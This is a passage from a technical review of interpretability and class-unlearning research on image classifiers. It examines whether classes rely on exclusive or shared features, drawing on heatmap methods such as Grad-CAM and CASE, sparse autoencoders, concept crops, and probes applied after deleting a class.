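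A single classifier that chooses among all the classes is a stricter test, because it has to distinguish beetles from other insects. Stępień and colleagues trained one on the reconstructed activations and applied the graded edit. With the Hard variant, accuracy on the target classes fell by 82 points more than when they shuffled the edit's strengths among the features associated with the class. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 1.1 points. This is the paper's best evidence for a targeted effect, though the 1.1 points are again an average, and deleting a class from the network itself is a wider test.

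### Another run, another dictionary

Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Stępień and colleagues cite this instability as a reason for using labels. Another reason they cite is the argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that there is no single correct set of features for an autoencoder to find.

The problem also occurs in vision models. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data and matched the resulting features. The average similarity was 92% for DUNE, 87% for an autoencoder designed to be stable, and lower for the other autoencoders. Chatzoudis and colleagues compared 13 autoencoders of different sizes and sparsity levels. Different autoencoders moved a picture's activations in directions with cosine similarities as low as 0.14, yet accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between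 64.1% and 64.6%.

In *SALVE*, too, the features varied over ten random starts, but suppressing a class's dominant feature had much the same effect each time. That consistency may be enough for someone who only wants to suppress a class.

A single dictionary isn't enough to show that a feature is exclusive to one class. In the example at the start of this section, one training run might find "wheel" and "row", and another might find "car" and "bus". Both dictionaries could be used to suppress buses, but only the first contains a shared feature. The number of exclusive features in a single dictionary may therefore depend more on the autoencoder than on the classifier.

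Training with labels might make dictionaries more consistent. Stępień and colleagues suggest that a class signal could reduce several known faults of autoencoders, but they didn't test this directly. They trained each model from five random starts, and the Hard variant's score with 600 features removed varied little. This shows that its performance is stable, but the features could still differ between runs. A direct test would match features from different runs and check whether they belong to the same classes.

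## Explanations that subtract the evidence for rival classes

Training a sparse dictionary takes a great many pictures, whereas a heatmap needs only a trained classifier and one picture. But the parts that a heatmap colours for "fire engine" often support similar classes just as much. To isolate class-specific features, several researchers have therefore tried to subtract the evidence that a class shares with its rivals.

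### How Grad-CAM colours a picture

The best-known heatmap method comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016). It uses a late convolutional layer, where each channel's activations form a coarse grid (7 × 7 in a ResNet-50). For each channel $k$, it computes how much the score of class $c$ would rise if the channel's activations rose slightly. This is the gradient of the score, and its average over the grid is the channel's weight, $\alpha_{c,k}$. The heatmap's value at position $p$ is

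$$L_c(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, A_k(p)\Big)$$

where $A_k(p)$ is the channel's activation at that position. Enlarging this grid to the size of the picture gives the coloured overlay.

In a ResNet-50, only averaging and the final linear layer come after the grid, so $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the last-layer weight divided by the number of positions. Two classes with similar weights therefore get similar heatmaps. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a picture of a blue grosbeak. The heatmap for "blue grosbeak" is nearly identical to the one for "grandala", another blue bird, because the blue body raises both scores. In an example from *FM-G-CAM* (2023), the Grad-CAM maps for a picture's four most likely classes look alike.

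Grad-CAM had done well on earlier tests of class sensitivity. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, compared each picture's map for the most likely class with its map for the least likely one. The average correlation was 0.013 for Grad-CAM and 0.99 for guided backpropagation, an older method that mostly traces edges. *There and Back Again* (2020) reports a negative correlation for Grad-CAM. But comparing the most and least likely classes is an easy test. In one of Li and colleagues' pictures, these classes are "cat" and "bed", which have little in common. The complaint about Grad-CAM concerns closely competing classes.

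Similar maps are not obviously a fault. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange heatmap can come from a bad explanation method or a bad classifier, and that people can't tell which by looking. Likewise, the map may stay the same because the method ignores the chosen class, or because both classes rely on the same patch, as with the wheels of the bus and the car. Zhang and colleagues take the second view. They think Grad-CAM explains the score well enough, but that a single class's score is the wrong thing to explain when the classes are similar.

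### Subtracting a rival

Methods that contrast classes are older than CASE and Finer-CAM. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which Li and colleagues included in their comparison, makes a map for "elephant" and subtracts a map for "not elephant", which it obtains by reversing the signs of the elephant class's weights. Contrast-CAM, a 2020 method that AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024) describe in a tutorial, uses a loss that compares the predicted class with a named rival.

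Finer-CAM is the simplest of these methods. It replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with $s_c - \gamma s_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets how much of its score is subtracted. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary Grad-CAM. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average the channel weights over the three most similar classes. They subtract before setting negative values to zero, because subtracting one finished heatmap from another gave noisy results.

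CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues developed, also uses three rivals, but picks the ones that the network most often confuses with the target on a separate set of pictures. It computes the gradient of the target's score, $g$, and the average gradient of the rivals' scores, $\bar r$. Then it removes from $g$ the part that lies along $\bar r$:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g \cdot \bar r}{\lVert \bar r \rVert^2}\,\bar r$$

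What remains is at right angles to $\bar r$, and it replaces the usual channel weights in the heatmap.

Take three channels that detect wheels, ladders and badges. Suppose the gradient for "fire engine" is (3, 2, 0) and the average for its three rivals is (3, 0, 1). The product $g \cdot \bar r$ is 9 and $\lVert \bar r \rVert^2$ is 10, so CASE subtracts 0.9 times the rivals' average and is left with (0.3, 2, −0.9). These are the weights that each method would give to the three channels:

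| Channel | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM, strength 0.6 | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Ladder | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Badge | 0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

Grad-CAM would colour the wheels most strongly for both the fire engine and its average rival. CASE nearly removes the wheels and leaves the ladder as the main evidence. Given the same rivals, CASE and Finer-CAM differ only in the share of the rivals' average that they subtract. Finer-CAM uses a fixed share, while CASE calculates it from the gradients.

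### Projection and set subtraction

Williamson and colleagues describe their goal as a subtraction of sets, which leaves only the features that support the target and none of its rivals. In the example, only the ladder remains. Projection, which removes a component along a direction, only approximates this subtraction.

CASE gives the badge a weight of −0.9, even though the fire engine's score doesn't depend on the badge. The right angle requires this negative weight to cancel the small weight left on the wheel (3 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.9 = 0). On the heatmap, a patch that shows both a ladder and a badge gets 1.1 instead of 2, because the badge partly offsets the ladder's contribution.

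A shared feature can also remain after the subtraction. If the rivals' average were (1, 0, 3) instead, CASE would produce (2.7, 2, −0.9). The wheel would still have the largest weight, although it supports the rivals too. Another problem is that the rivals' weights can cancel when averaged. Suppose the three rivals have weights of 3, 0 and −3 for the ladder. The average is 0, so CASE keeps the ladder at its full weight of 2, even though the ladder raises one rival's score more than the fire engine's.

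Williamson and colleagues checked one way the projection could fail, which is that almost nothing would remain if the target's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the rivals' average. They counted a remainder as too small if it was less than a millionth of the original gradient's length, and found none among 4,774 maps. That threshold is so low that the result is almost guaranteed. A remainder of 1% would pass, even though the heatmap would then depend on a very small part of the original gradient. The typical length of the remainder would be more informative. In the fire engine example, the remainder is 61% of the original length.

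### The overlap test

To test whether maps depend on the class, Williamson and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and made one map for the most likely class and another for the second most likely. They measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50% ($p < 0.05$).

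CASE was compared with Grad-CAM and four of its variants on networks trained on ImageNet. The variants mainly differ in how they weight the channels. ScoreCAM, for example, masks the picture with each channel's map and measures the effect on the class score.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
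| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

CASE is the only method that passes on all four networks. However, a method can easily pass for the wrong reasons. Two unrelated random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels and pass comfortably, so a method that coloured an arbitrary patch for each class would look highly class-sensitive. ScoreCAM passes on the ResNet, but in the paper's pictures from a ResNet, its maps for the two classes often look identical or are missing.

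The threshold is also lenient. With hundreds of pictures, a median overlap slightly below 50% would pass, although nearly half of the coloured pixels would be the same for both classes. The maps also come from a coarse grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells, so the test mostly measures whether the two maps peak in the same place.

### Why CASE could hardly fail

CASE removes the features that classes share, so its design alone makes a good result likely on a test that measures how much the classes' maps have in common.

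The geometry is clearest when two classes are each other's only rival. If the fire engine has weights (3, 2, 0) and its rival has weights (3, 0, 1), the cosine between them is 0.79. CASE changes the fire engine's weights to (0.3, 2, −0.9), as before, and the rival's to (0.92, −1.38, 1), and the cosine becomes −0.79. When each of two vectors loses its component along the other, the cosine between them always changes sign and keeps its size. So the more alike two classes are, the more opposed CASE makes their weights, whatever the network has learned. Full subtraction goes further, because fire engine minus rival is the exact negative of rival minus fire engine, so no patch can have colour in both maps.

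With three rivals the effect is less exact, because the second most likely class may be only one of the three or not among them. Williamson and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 rivals and found that the number made little difference to the overlap. None of the five methods they compared with CASE subtracts a rival, so the comparison can't show whether projection is better than plain subtraction.

A good control would run the test on an untrained network, where the class weights are random and there are no learned features to isolate. If CASE passed there as well, the low overlap would reflect the projection rather than the classifier. Another control would keep the trained network but subtract three randomly chosen classes instead of the three it confuses with the target.

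### Hiding the coloured pixels

Low overlap is only useful if the coloured pixels matter to the network. Williamson and colleagues therefore hid the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its predicted class fell. These are the average drops in percentage points:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
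| LayerCAM | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| ScoreCAM | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |

The differences between CASE and Grad-CAM were not statistically significant on any network. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as better than CASE on VGG, but in the paper's table Grad-CAM++ did worse, with a drop of 10.2 points.

Williamson and colleagues explain the VGG result by saying that the regions that distinguish a class aren't always the ones that most affect the network's confidence. This is reasonable, but it also applies to the other three networks. The test measures confidence in the target, while CASE is meant to find what separates the target from its rivals. Hiding the wheels of a bus lowers confidence in "bus" without changing its lead over "car". So neither a good nor a poor result on this test shows whether CASE found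 distinguishing features.

Zhang and colleagues used a more suitable measure, which they call the relative confidence drop. They subtract the change in the closest rival's probability from the change in the target's:

$$RD = (p_c - p_c^{*}) - (p_d - p_d^{*})$$

Here $p$ and $p^{*}$ are probabilities before and after hiding the pixels, $c$ is the target and $d$ is the rival. With the top 5% of pixels hidden, the relative drop rose from 17.4 points with Grad-CAM to 19.2 with Finer-CAM on a set of 525 bird species, and from 10.1 to 11.2 on CUB. These gains are modest, but a standard measure that tracks only the target's confidence showed almost no difference between the two methods.

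The results also depended on which rival the researchers subtracted. On the 525 species, subtracting only the second most likely class gave a relative drop of 19.8 points. Subtracting only the third gave 17.8, and subtracting only the fourth gave 17.4, the same as no subtraction. Subtracting the closest rival predictably works best, because the relative drop always compares the target with that rival. But the choice of rival should matter much less if subtraction isolated features exclusive to the target, so the method instead finds features that distinguish the target from the subtracted rival.

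The relative drop also has a weakness, because it uses probabilities instead of scores. In the bus example, removing the wheel gives a relative drop of about 9 points, even though it doesn't change the bus's lead over the car. Removing the row of windows gives 89 points, so the measure still ranks the two features correctly. Measuring the change in the difference between the bus and car scores would avoid the problem.

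### Is the DenseNet layer really sparse?

All six methods pass the overlap test on DenseNet. To find out why, Williamson and colleagues examined the layer they used for the maps, which in DenseNet-201 was the last convolution. On average, fewer than 20 of its channels were active for a class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. They conclude that the layer is sparse and selective, with a few active channels that differ from class to class.

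They don't give the total number of channels. In the standard DenseNet-201, each layer of the last block adds 32 channels to those it receives, so the last convolution would have only 32. If about 20 of those are active, the number is low because the layer is small, not because its activations are sparse.

Williamson and colleagues also tried the final normalization layer, which collects the channels of the whole block. Active channels there peaked at around 1,050, which they describe as nearly all the channels. But the standard network has 1,920 channels at that point, so the peak is about 55%, similar to the share in the layer they call sparse.

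The overlap test gave very different results for the larger layer, where only CASE and ScoreCAM passed and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and AblationCAM failed. The results for DenseNet in the table above therefore depend on using a layer that supplies fewer than 2% of the channels available to the classifier. Heatmaps from that layer leave out most of the evidence for any class.

The researchers retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from five random starts, and every method passed each time. They take this as a sign that class sensitivity is a stable property of the architecture. But retraining doesn't change the size of the layer. They could test their explanation by drawing 32 channels at random from the larger layer and repeating the overlap test. If most methods passed there too, the small number of channels would be enough to explain the result.

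### Building a class from other classes' pictures

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) represent the evidence for a class with a few small crops from photographs instead of a coloured picture. They then test the crops on the network.

They start with 500 pictures that a ResNet-50 assigns to a class, whether correctly or not. At each position in the last convolutional layer, they estimate how much the activations contribute to the class score. They drop the positions that lower the score and give more weight to those that raise it most. They then extract four concepts using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. To illustrate each concept, they search 11.5 million crops of ImageNet pictures for the one whose activations are most similar to it.

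They pasted the four crops into a single picture and tested whether the network predicted the class. It did for 99.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. That isn't very surprising, since the network may already classify a single crop from a picture of a basketball game as basketball. So they ran a stricter version using only crops that the network assigns to some other class. The network still predicted the intended class from the combined picture for 911 classes.

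For "basketball", the network had labelled the four crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar". It classified the combined picture as basketball with 96% confidence. With only the two volleyball crops, which show a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, its confidence was 87%.

This is good evidence that a class doesn't need exclusive features. Suppose one crop gives volleyball 3 points and basketball 2, and another gives jack-o'-lantern 3 points and basketball 2. The classifier would label the first crop volleyball and the second jack-o'-lantern. Together they give basketball 4 points and the other two classes 3 each, so only the combination is specific to basketball.

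The result is weaker evidence that the four concepts are the ones the network normally uses. The stricter test excludes a crop if basketball is the network's first choice, but not if it is a close second, and there may be many such crops among the 11.5 million searched. A useful control would be to paste together four crops for which basketball is the second choice, selected without using the concepts. If this worked for about as many classes, the test's success would be little evidence that the network uses those concepts.

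### Malamutes and huskies

Single-class explanations can fail when two classes are very similar. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, the four concepts for "Alaskan malamute" mostly showed dog faces. When Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted the crops for these concepts together, the network gave "Siberian husky" 42% and "Alaskan malamute" only 26%.

They trained a linear classifier to separate activations that support one of the two breeds from those that support the other. They then extracted concepts again, giving more weight to activations further on the malamute side. The network classified the new crops as "Alaskan malamute" with 81% confidence. Three of the four concepts showed grass, which suggests that the network partly relies on the background.

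They tested this by pasting patches into 128 pictures that the network had classified as huskies. These are the average probabilities:

| Patch | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Black | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Grass | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Tail crop | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Dog-head crop | 44.4% | 32.5% |

The black patch is a good control because any patch hides part of the picture. Compared with the black patch, grass raised the "malamute" score by 2.9 points and lowered the "husky" score by 2.6. So the network does use grass as evidence for "malamute" over "husky", but the effect is small and "husky" stays ahead on average.

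The dog head came from the concepts chosen to separate malamutes from huskies, yet it raised "husky" by 28 points and "malamute" by 24. Evidently, a feature that two classes share can remain after a procedure designed to remove it.

Herdt and Otero Baguer also tested the linear classifiers on random pairs of ImageNet classes. They took a picture of one class and moved its activations in the last convolutional layer towards the other class. The probability of the second class rose from almost zero to 99.5% on average. This is a fairly easy test, because random pairs are rarely as similar as two breeds of sled dog and because the figure uses the best of ten step sizes. In the closest earlier layer they tested, the same procedure reached only 37.5%.

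### Dividing up the difference between two scores

The heatmap methods subtract the evidence for the rival class and show only what is left, which hides how much evidence the two classes share. Visser and colleagues' method, contrastive concept importance, splits each concept's contribution to the difference between the target's and rival's scores into its effect on each score.

In the fire engine example, the wheel adds 3 to the fire engine's score and 3 to the average rival's, so it doesn't change the fire engine's lead. Visser and colleagues call this effect shared. The ladder adds 2 to the fire engine's score and nothing to the rivals', so its effect is one-sided. If the ladder also lowered the rivals' scores, its effect would be directly contrastive, or opposing. As long as the ladder's average effect on the rivals is 0, CASE gives it a weight of 2 whether or not it raises an individual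 rival's score, whereas this method would show the difference for each rival.

Visser and colleagues compute the contributions with integrated gradients. This method raises all the concepts gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the lead along the way. When only a linear layer follows, a concept's contribution is its amount multiplied by its effect per unit.

The explanations use ten concepts per class, which only approximate the activations. The researchers therefore also removed concepts directly from the original activations, and they advise against relying on the exact sizes of the contributions. The signs and ranking of the contributions were more reliable. Over the 202 pairs of classes, the ranking beat both random concepts and a standard ranking by importance to the target class, most clearly for concepts that favour the rival. This makes sense,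 because a list of the most important beagle concepts doesn't show which of them help the foxhound more.

They also checked whether the top two concepts were specific to a pair or reflected a broader category. After removing the concepts, they measured the change in the target's lead over the rival, $\Delta_{\text{pair}}$, and the change in the lead of a whole group, such as dogs, over everything else, $\Delta_{\text{group}}$. Their specificity score is

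$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{pair}}}{\Delta_{\text{pair}} + \Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

with both changes taken as positive numbers. A score of 0.5 means that the removal affects both equally. For the beagle and the English foxhound, removing the concepts also changed the evidence for dogs in general, so the score was low. It tended to rise as the rival became less similar, and the researchers found the same pattern across 12 target classes.

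A feature can have high "specificity" against a distant rival even when many classes share it. A dog's face, for example, can strongly distinguish a beagle from a fire engine, but dozens of other breeds have the same kind of face. The score against the most similar rival is the one that matters for finding features specific to beagles.

Each explanation covers only one pair of classes, and its ten concepts come only from pictures of the target class. Visser and colleagues suggest using a shared dictionary, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, so that researchers could compare all classes on the same concepts. If the last layer is linear, calculating each concept's effect on all 1,000 class scores would then take little computation. A concept that raised only the beagle score would be exclusive to beagles, at least in that layer.

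## Deleting a class

If a concept raised only the beagle score, switching it off would stop the network from recognising beagles without affecting any other class. But if the network recognises beagles by features it also uses for other breeds, deleting the beagle class should either make it worse at recognising those breeds or leave much of the evidence for beagles in place.

In class unlearning, researchers change a trained network so that it no longer recognises one class but still recognises the rest, for instance because a person has asked a face-recognition service to forget them. Training masks without one class or removing class-labelled sparse features has a similar effect. Unlearning researchers also compare the changed network with one retrained from scratch without any pictures of the deleted class. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so they look for edits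 that achieve a similar result with less.

### Removing only what the other classes don't use

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, try to separate a class's own directions from the shared ones before deleting anything. They run a small number of pictures through the network and record each layer's activations, separately for the deleted class and for the remaining classes. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds the main directions in each set. If $P_f$ projects activations onto the deleted class's directions and $P_r$ projects them onto those of the remaining classes, the part to remove is

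$$P_{\text{dis}} = P_f\,(I - P_r)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $I - P_r$ drops every direction that the remaining classes use. The researchers then rewrite the layer's weights so that the layer responds to $x - xP_{\text{dis}}$ instead of the original activations $x$.

In the bus example with a constant of −1 in the bus score, deleting the bus class leaves the car and the bird. These classes use the wheel and the feather, so the edit removes only the row of windows. This changes a bus from (wheel 1, row 1) to (wheel 1, row 0), the same values as a car, and the network classifies it as a car.

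If we add a tram that shows a row of windows but no wheels, the remaining classes together use the wheel, the row of windows and the feather. $P_{\text{dis}}$ is then zero and the edit does nothing, because the bus has no feature of its own to delete. The network can still recognise a bus by its combination of features.

Kodge and colleagues avoid this problem by protecting directions only partly. They weight each direction by how much of the activations it accounts for, try several strengths, and keep the best result. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this reduced accuracy on the deleted class to below 1%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by about 1.5%. That second figure is an average over many classes, so accuracy on a few of them could have fallen much more.

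Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied the projection method to smaller networks. Deleting one CIFAR-10 class worked, though accuracy on the other nine fell by two points. When they deleted three classes at once, the network still recognised 57% of the pictures from those classes, and when they deleted ten CIFAR-100 classes, it recognised 56%. Several classes together use more directions than one class does, so they overlap more with the remaining classes. This may explain the failure, though badly chosen strength settings could also cause it.

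### Harm to the nearest classes

If deleting a class damages other classes through shared features, accuracy should drop most for the classes most similar to the deleted one. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, tested this by deleting the digit 9 from a network trained on MNIST. They used two common methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the deleted pictures, and the random-label method trains the network on those pictures with random labels. With both methods, accuracy dropped more for digits whose activations were closer to those of the 9.

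Drops in accuracy on the remaining classes were measured against a network retrained without the deleted class, not against the original network. The baseline matters because deleting a class also removes a possible wrong answer for images of the other classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gao and colleagues, retraining without one class raised accuracy on the other nine from 94.0% to 94.7%. The random-label method left it at 92.9%, which is 1.1 points below the original network but 1.8 points below the retrained one.

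Dolgova and Stich also derived the pattern for a simple case, a linear model from which gradient ascent deletes a single example $x_f$. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error on a remaining example $x_q$ is approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ doesn't depend on $x_q$. If we scale the bus, car and bird activations to length 1, the squared product is 0.5 for bus and car and 0 for bus and bird. The car suffers because of the wheel, and the bird isn't affected. In a deep network the features themselves change during the deletion, so this formula is only a guide.

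The usual remedy is to train on the remaining pictures while deleting the class. According to the theory, this can restore the right answers on those pictures but not necessarily on new pictures that resemble the deleted ones. Testing only on the training pictures could therefore miss errors on new ones.

The size of the harm also depends on the labels the method gives the deleted pictures. Dolgova and Stich replaced random labels with the predictions of a small network trained only on the remaining pictures closest to the deleted ones. When they deleted part of a CIFAR-100 class, this brought the edited network much closer to the retrained one. Both edits started from the same network, with the same shared features, so harm to neighbours shows that classes are connected but is a poor measure of how much they share.

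Sometimes the forgetting is meant to spread beyond the deleted images. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) deleted sketches of lions and found that their network also forgot lions in photographs, clip art and paintings, with some effect on the most similar class. Their training included a term that pushes the network to forget images in proportion to their similarity to the deleted ones. They say that some of the spread occurs even without this term, because the classes share most of the network.

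### Why a whole class is easier to delete than one kind of fish

With that term switched off, Ahmed and colleagues deleted each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. The network completely stopped recognising the deleted class, and the other nine kept 98.5% of their earlier accuracy on average. That average could include a much larger loss in one class, which would have kept only 86.5% of its earlier accuracy if the other eight had lost nothing. The result still looks like the clean deletion that would be possible if each class had its own features.

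Deleting a class doesn't require features exclusive to that class. Subtracting 100 from the bus score would stop the network from ever predicting "bus", without changing any other score or any feature. Gao and colleagues tested a similar case by running seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 but letting them change only the last layer. Accuracy on the deleted class was zero or almost zero, and accuracy on the other nine was between 93% and 95%, about as good as when the methods could change the whole network.

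They also worked out that, if the features stay fixed, gradient ascent on a last layer that has undergone neural collapse turns the deleted class's weight vector until it points directly away from the average activations of that class's pictures. Those activations still form a tight cluster, but the network now gives the pictures the lowest possible score for their own class.

A classifier has no separate score that can be lowered to delete only part of a class. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five of the dataset's 100 classes. There, aquarium fish share the label "fish" with flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. Lowering the "fish" score would delete all five, so a method has to find something that distinguishes aquarium fish from the other four.

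Cheng and colleagues delete a class in two stages. They first raise the loss on the deleted pictures while holding the loss on unrelated groups at its original level, which typically lowers accuracy on the siblings. They then train on the siblings again, removing from each update any component that would change the average loss on the deleted pictures or on the unrelated groups.

In its standard form, the second stage restores part of what the first stage deleted. The average loss on the deleted pictures stays the same, but the network recognises more and more of them. Suppose four deleted pictures each have a loss of 3, which means a probability of 5% for "fish". After retraining on the siblings, two that look like trout might have a loss of 0.1 and the other two a loss of 5.9. The average is still 3, but the probability of "fish" is now 90% for the first two.

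To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$ and $b_1 \le \dots \le b_N$, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

For the four pictures this is 2.9, although the average hasn't changed.

Part of this entanglement comes from the training task. All five kinds of fish had the same label, so the network wasn't trained to distinguish an aquarium fish from a trout. The difficulty of separating them is good evidence that kinds within one label share features, but weaker evidence about classes the network has learned to tell apart.

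An entanglement score from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, helps to explain why whole classes are easier. It divides the spread of activations within the deleted and remaining sets by the distance between the two sets:

$$ES = \frac{\text{spread of remaining set} + \text{spread of deleted set}}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_f - \mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

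Here $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the mean activations of the remaining set, the deleted set and all the pictures, and each spread is the average squared distance from the set's own mean. Zhao and colleagues deleted sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, chosen by distance from the overall mean and not by class, with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method they tried did worse on more entangled sets, and methods that change labels did especially badly.

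For a whole class in a fully collapsed ten-class network, the same formula gives about 2, so in the layer that Zhao and colleagues measured, deleting such a class is far easier than even their easiest case. But the formula covers only that layer, which comes just before the class scores. Classes that are fully separate there can still share features in earlier layers, as the neural collapse example showed.

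### Probes after a deletion

A network that never answers "bus" may still contain everything it needs to recognise one. To check, Gao and colleagues froze each edited network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer activations, using labelled pictures of every class, including the deleted one. These are their results for one deleted CIFAR-10 class:

| Network | Own accuracy, deleted class | Probe accuracy, deleted class | Own accuracy, other nine |
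|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent plus normal training on the rest | 0% | 67.1% | 92.9% |
| Projection, Kodge and colleagues | 0% | 61.8% | 92.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 94.7% |

The probe did almost as well on the network treated with the random-label method as on the original network. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of unlearning, because the method mostly changes the last layer's weights and leaves the features alone.

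The retrained network in the last row never saw the class, so its 77.4% probe accuracy can't be left over from training on it. Random labels exceed that figure by 15 points, and only this excess is evidence that the deletion left traces. The projection method's probe accuracy is 16 points below the retrained network's, so it seems to have removed information that a network learns from the other nine classes alone. It also had the lowest accuracy on those nine, as we would expect if it damaged features used to recognize them.

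In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found the same pattern in a Swin-T, a vision transformer, on Tiny ImageNet. They deleted ten classes, one at a time, using DELETE, a method that trains the network to match its earlier outputs with the deleted class masked out. Accuracy on the deleted class was 0–2% for eight of the classes, and 26% and 28% for the other two. Linear probes on the same networks still recognised 76–98% of the deleted class's pictures.

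The probes' average score of 84.4% after DELETE does not by itself show that the deletion failed, because they averaged 88.2% on networks retrained without the class, with scores from 82% to 96%. They averaged 87.8% on the original networks, which had trained on these classes. The probes therefore recognized a class as well using a network trained without it as using one that had learned it.

The retrained networks may be a weaker control than they seem. The Swin-T networks reached 86% accuracy, which is very hard to do on Tiny ImageNet without first training on a larger collection, usually ImageNet, which contains the same classes. If these networks started that way, they had already trained on the deleted class, and only the later training left it out.

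Dehghani and colleagues also looked for traces of a deleted class by testing whether changing only the last layer could bring it back. On CIFAR-10, networks edited with a method called Bad Teacher recognised 96% of the deleted class's pictures after this change, on average, while retrained networks recognised 33%. So some methods leave much more behind than retraining does, even though both kinds of network have close to zero accuracy on the deleted class before the last layer is changed.

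### Recognising a class the network never saw

The retrained network's probe score is the most informative number for studying shared features, though the unlearning literature mostly treats it as a nuisance because it sets a high minimum for every other result. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) measured it in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of deleted classes. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a linear probe recognised 75.5% of the pictures from classes that the retrained network had never seen, compared with the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

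The probe learns from labelled pictures of the missing classes, so some of its success might come from those pictures rather than from what the network learned. Cai and colleagues checked this by testing the probe on a network with random weights, where it scored 4.6%. Nearly all of the 75.5% therefore depends on features that the network learned from other classes.

If a probe can identify buses in a network retrained without bus images, that is strong evidence for shared features. Retraining rules out the main alternative, that the probe relies on a feature exclusive to buses, because nothing in the training images would lead the network to develop one. Suppose the network has learned wheels from cars and rows of windows from trams, and each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A probe can add the two and identify buses, because the sum is 2 for a bus and at most 1 for a car, a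 tram or a bird.

Cai and colleagues also found that probes recognise the missing classes better when the network is more accurate. Across 36 settings, the probe's score on the missing classes rose with its score on the remaining classes in the original network. Easy datasets alone could produce this trend, since both scores would be high on them. But the dataset can't explain why recognition of the missing classes also rose with accuracy on the remaining ones during a network's retraining.

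Averaged over 21 settings, the probe scored 80.1% on the original networks and 78.4% on the retrained ones. This small gap is weak evidence that training on a class adds almost nothing. In more than half of the settings, only the last layer of a frozen, pretrained network is retrained, so the features are identical by design.

Training on a class sometimes adds a good deal to what a network learns. Cai and colleagues also studied networks that label every pixel of a photograph. When they retrained one without five of its object classes, the overlap between the probe's predicted regions and the true regions for those classes fell from 67.6% to 42.3%. The original network must have learned something from these classes that the retrained network didn't learn from the others, though it may not be exclusive to them.

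### Available or in use

As with any probe, these results show that the information is available, not that the original network uses it. A network trained on buses may learn and rely on a dedicated bus detector, even though wheels and windows would have been enough. We can't determine from the retrained network's features whether the original relies on such a detector or on wheels and windows.

Csordás and colleagues found weights that only one class needs. These weights might combine shared features, or they might detect something found only in that class. One way to find out would be to match the original network's features with those of a network retrained without the class, then remove from the original only the features that have no match. If accuracy on the class collapsed, that would suggest the original network depends on features it doesn't learn from the other classes. The control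 would be to remove the same number of randomly chosen features.

A linear probe's low accuracy is also only weak evidence that the information is gone. Cai and colleagues tested LEACE, a method that makes the average activations of all classes equal. Across the 21 settings, LEACE cut the linear probe's accuracy to 22.8%, but a small neural network trained on the same activations still recognised 71.0% of the pictures.

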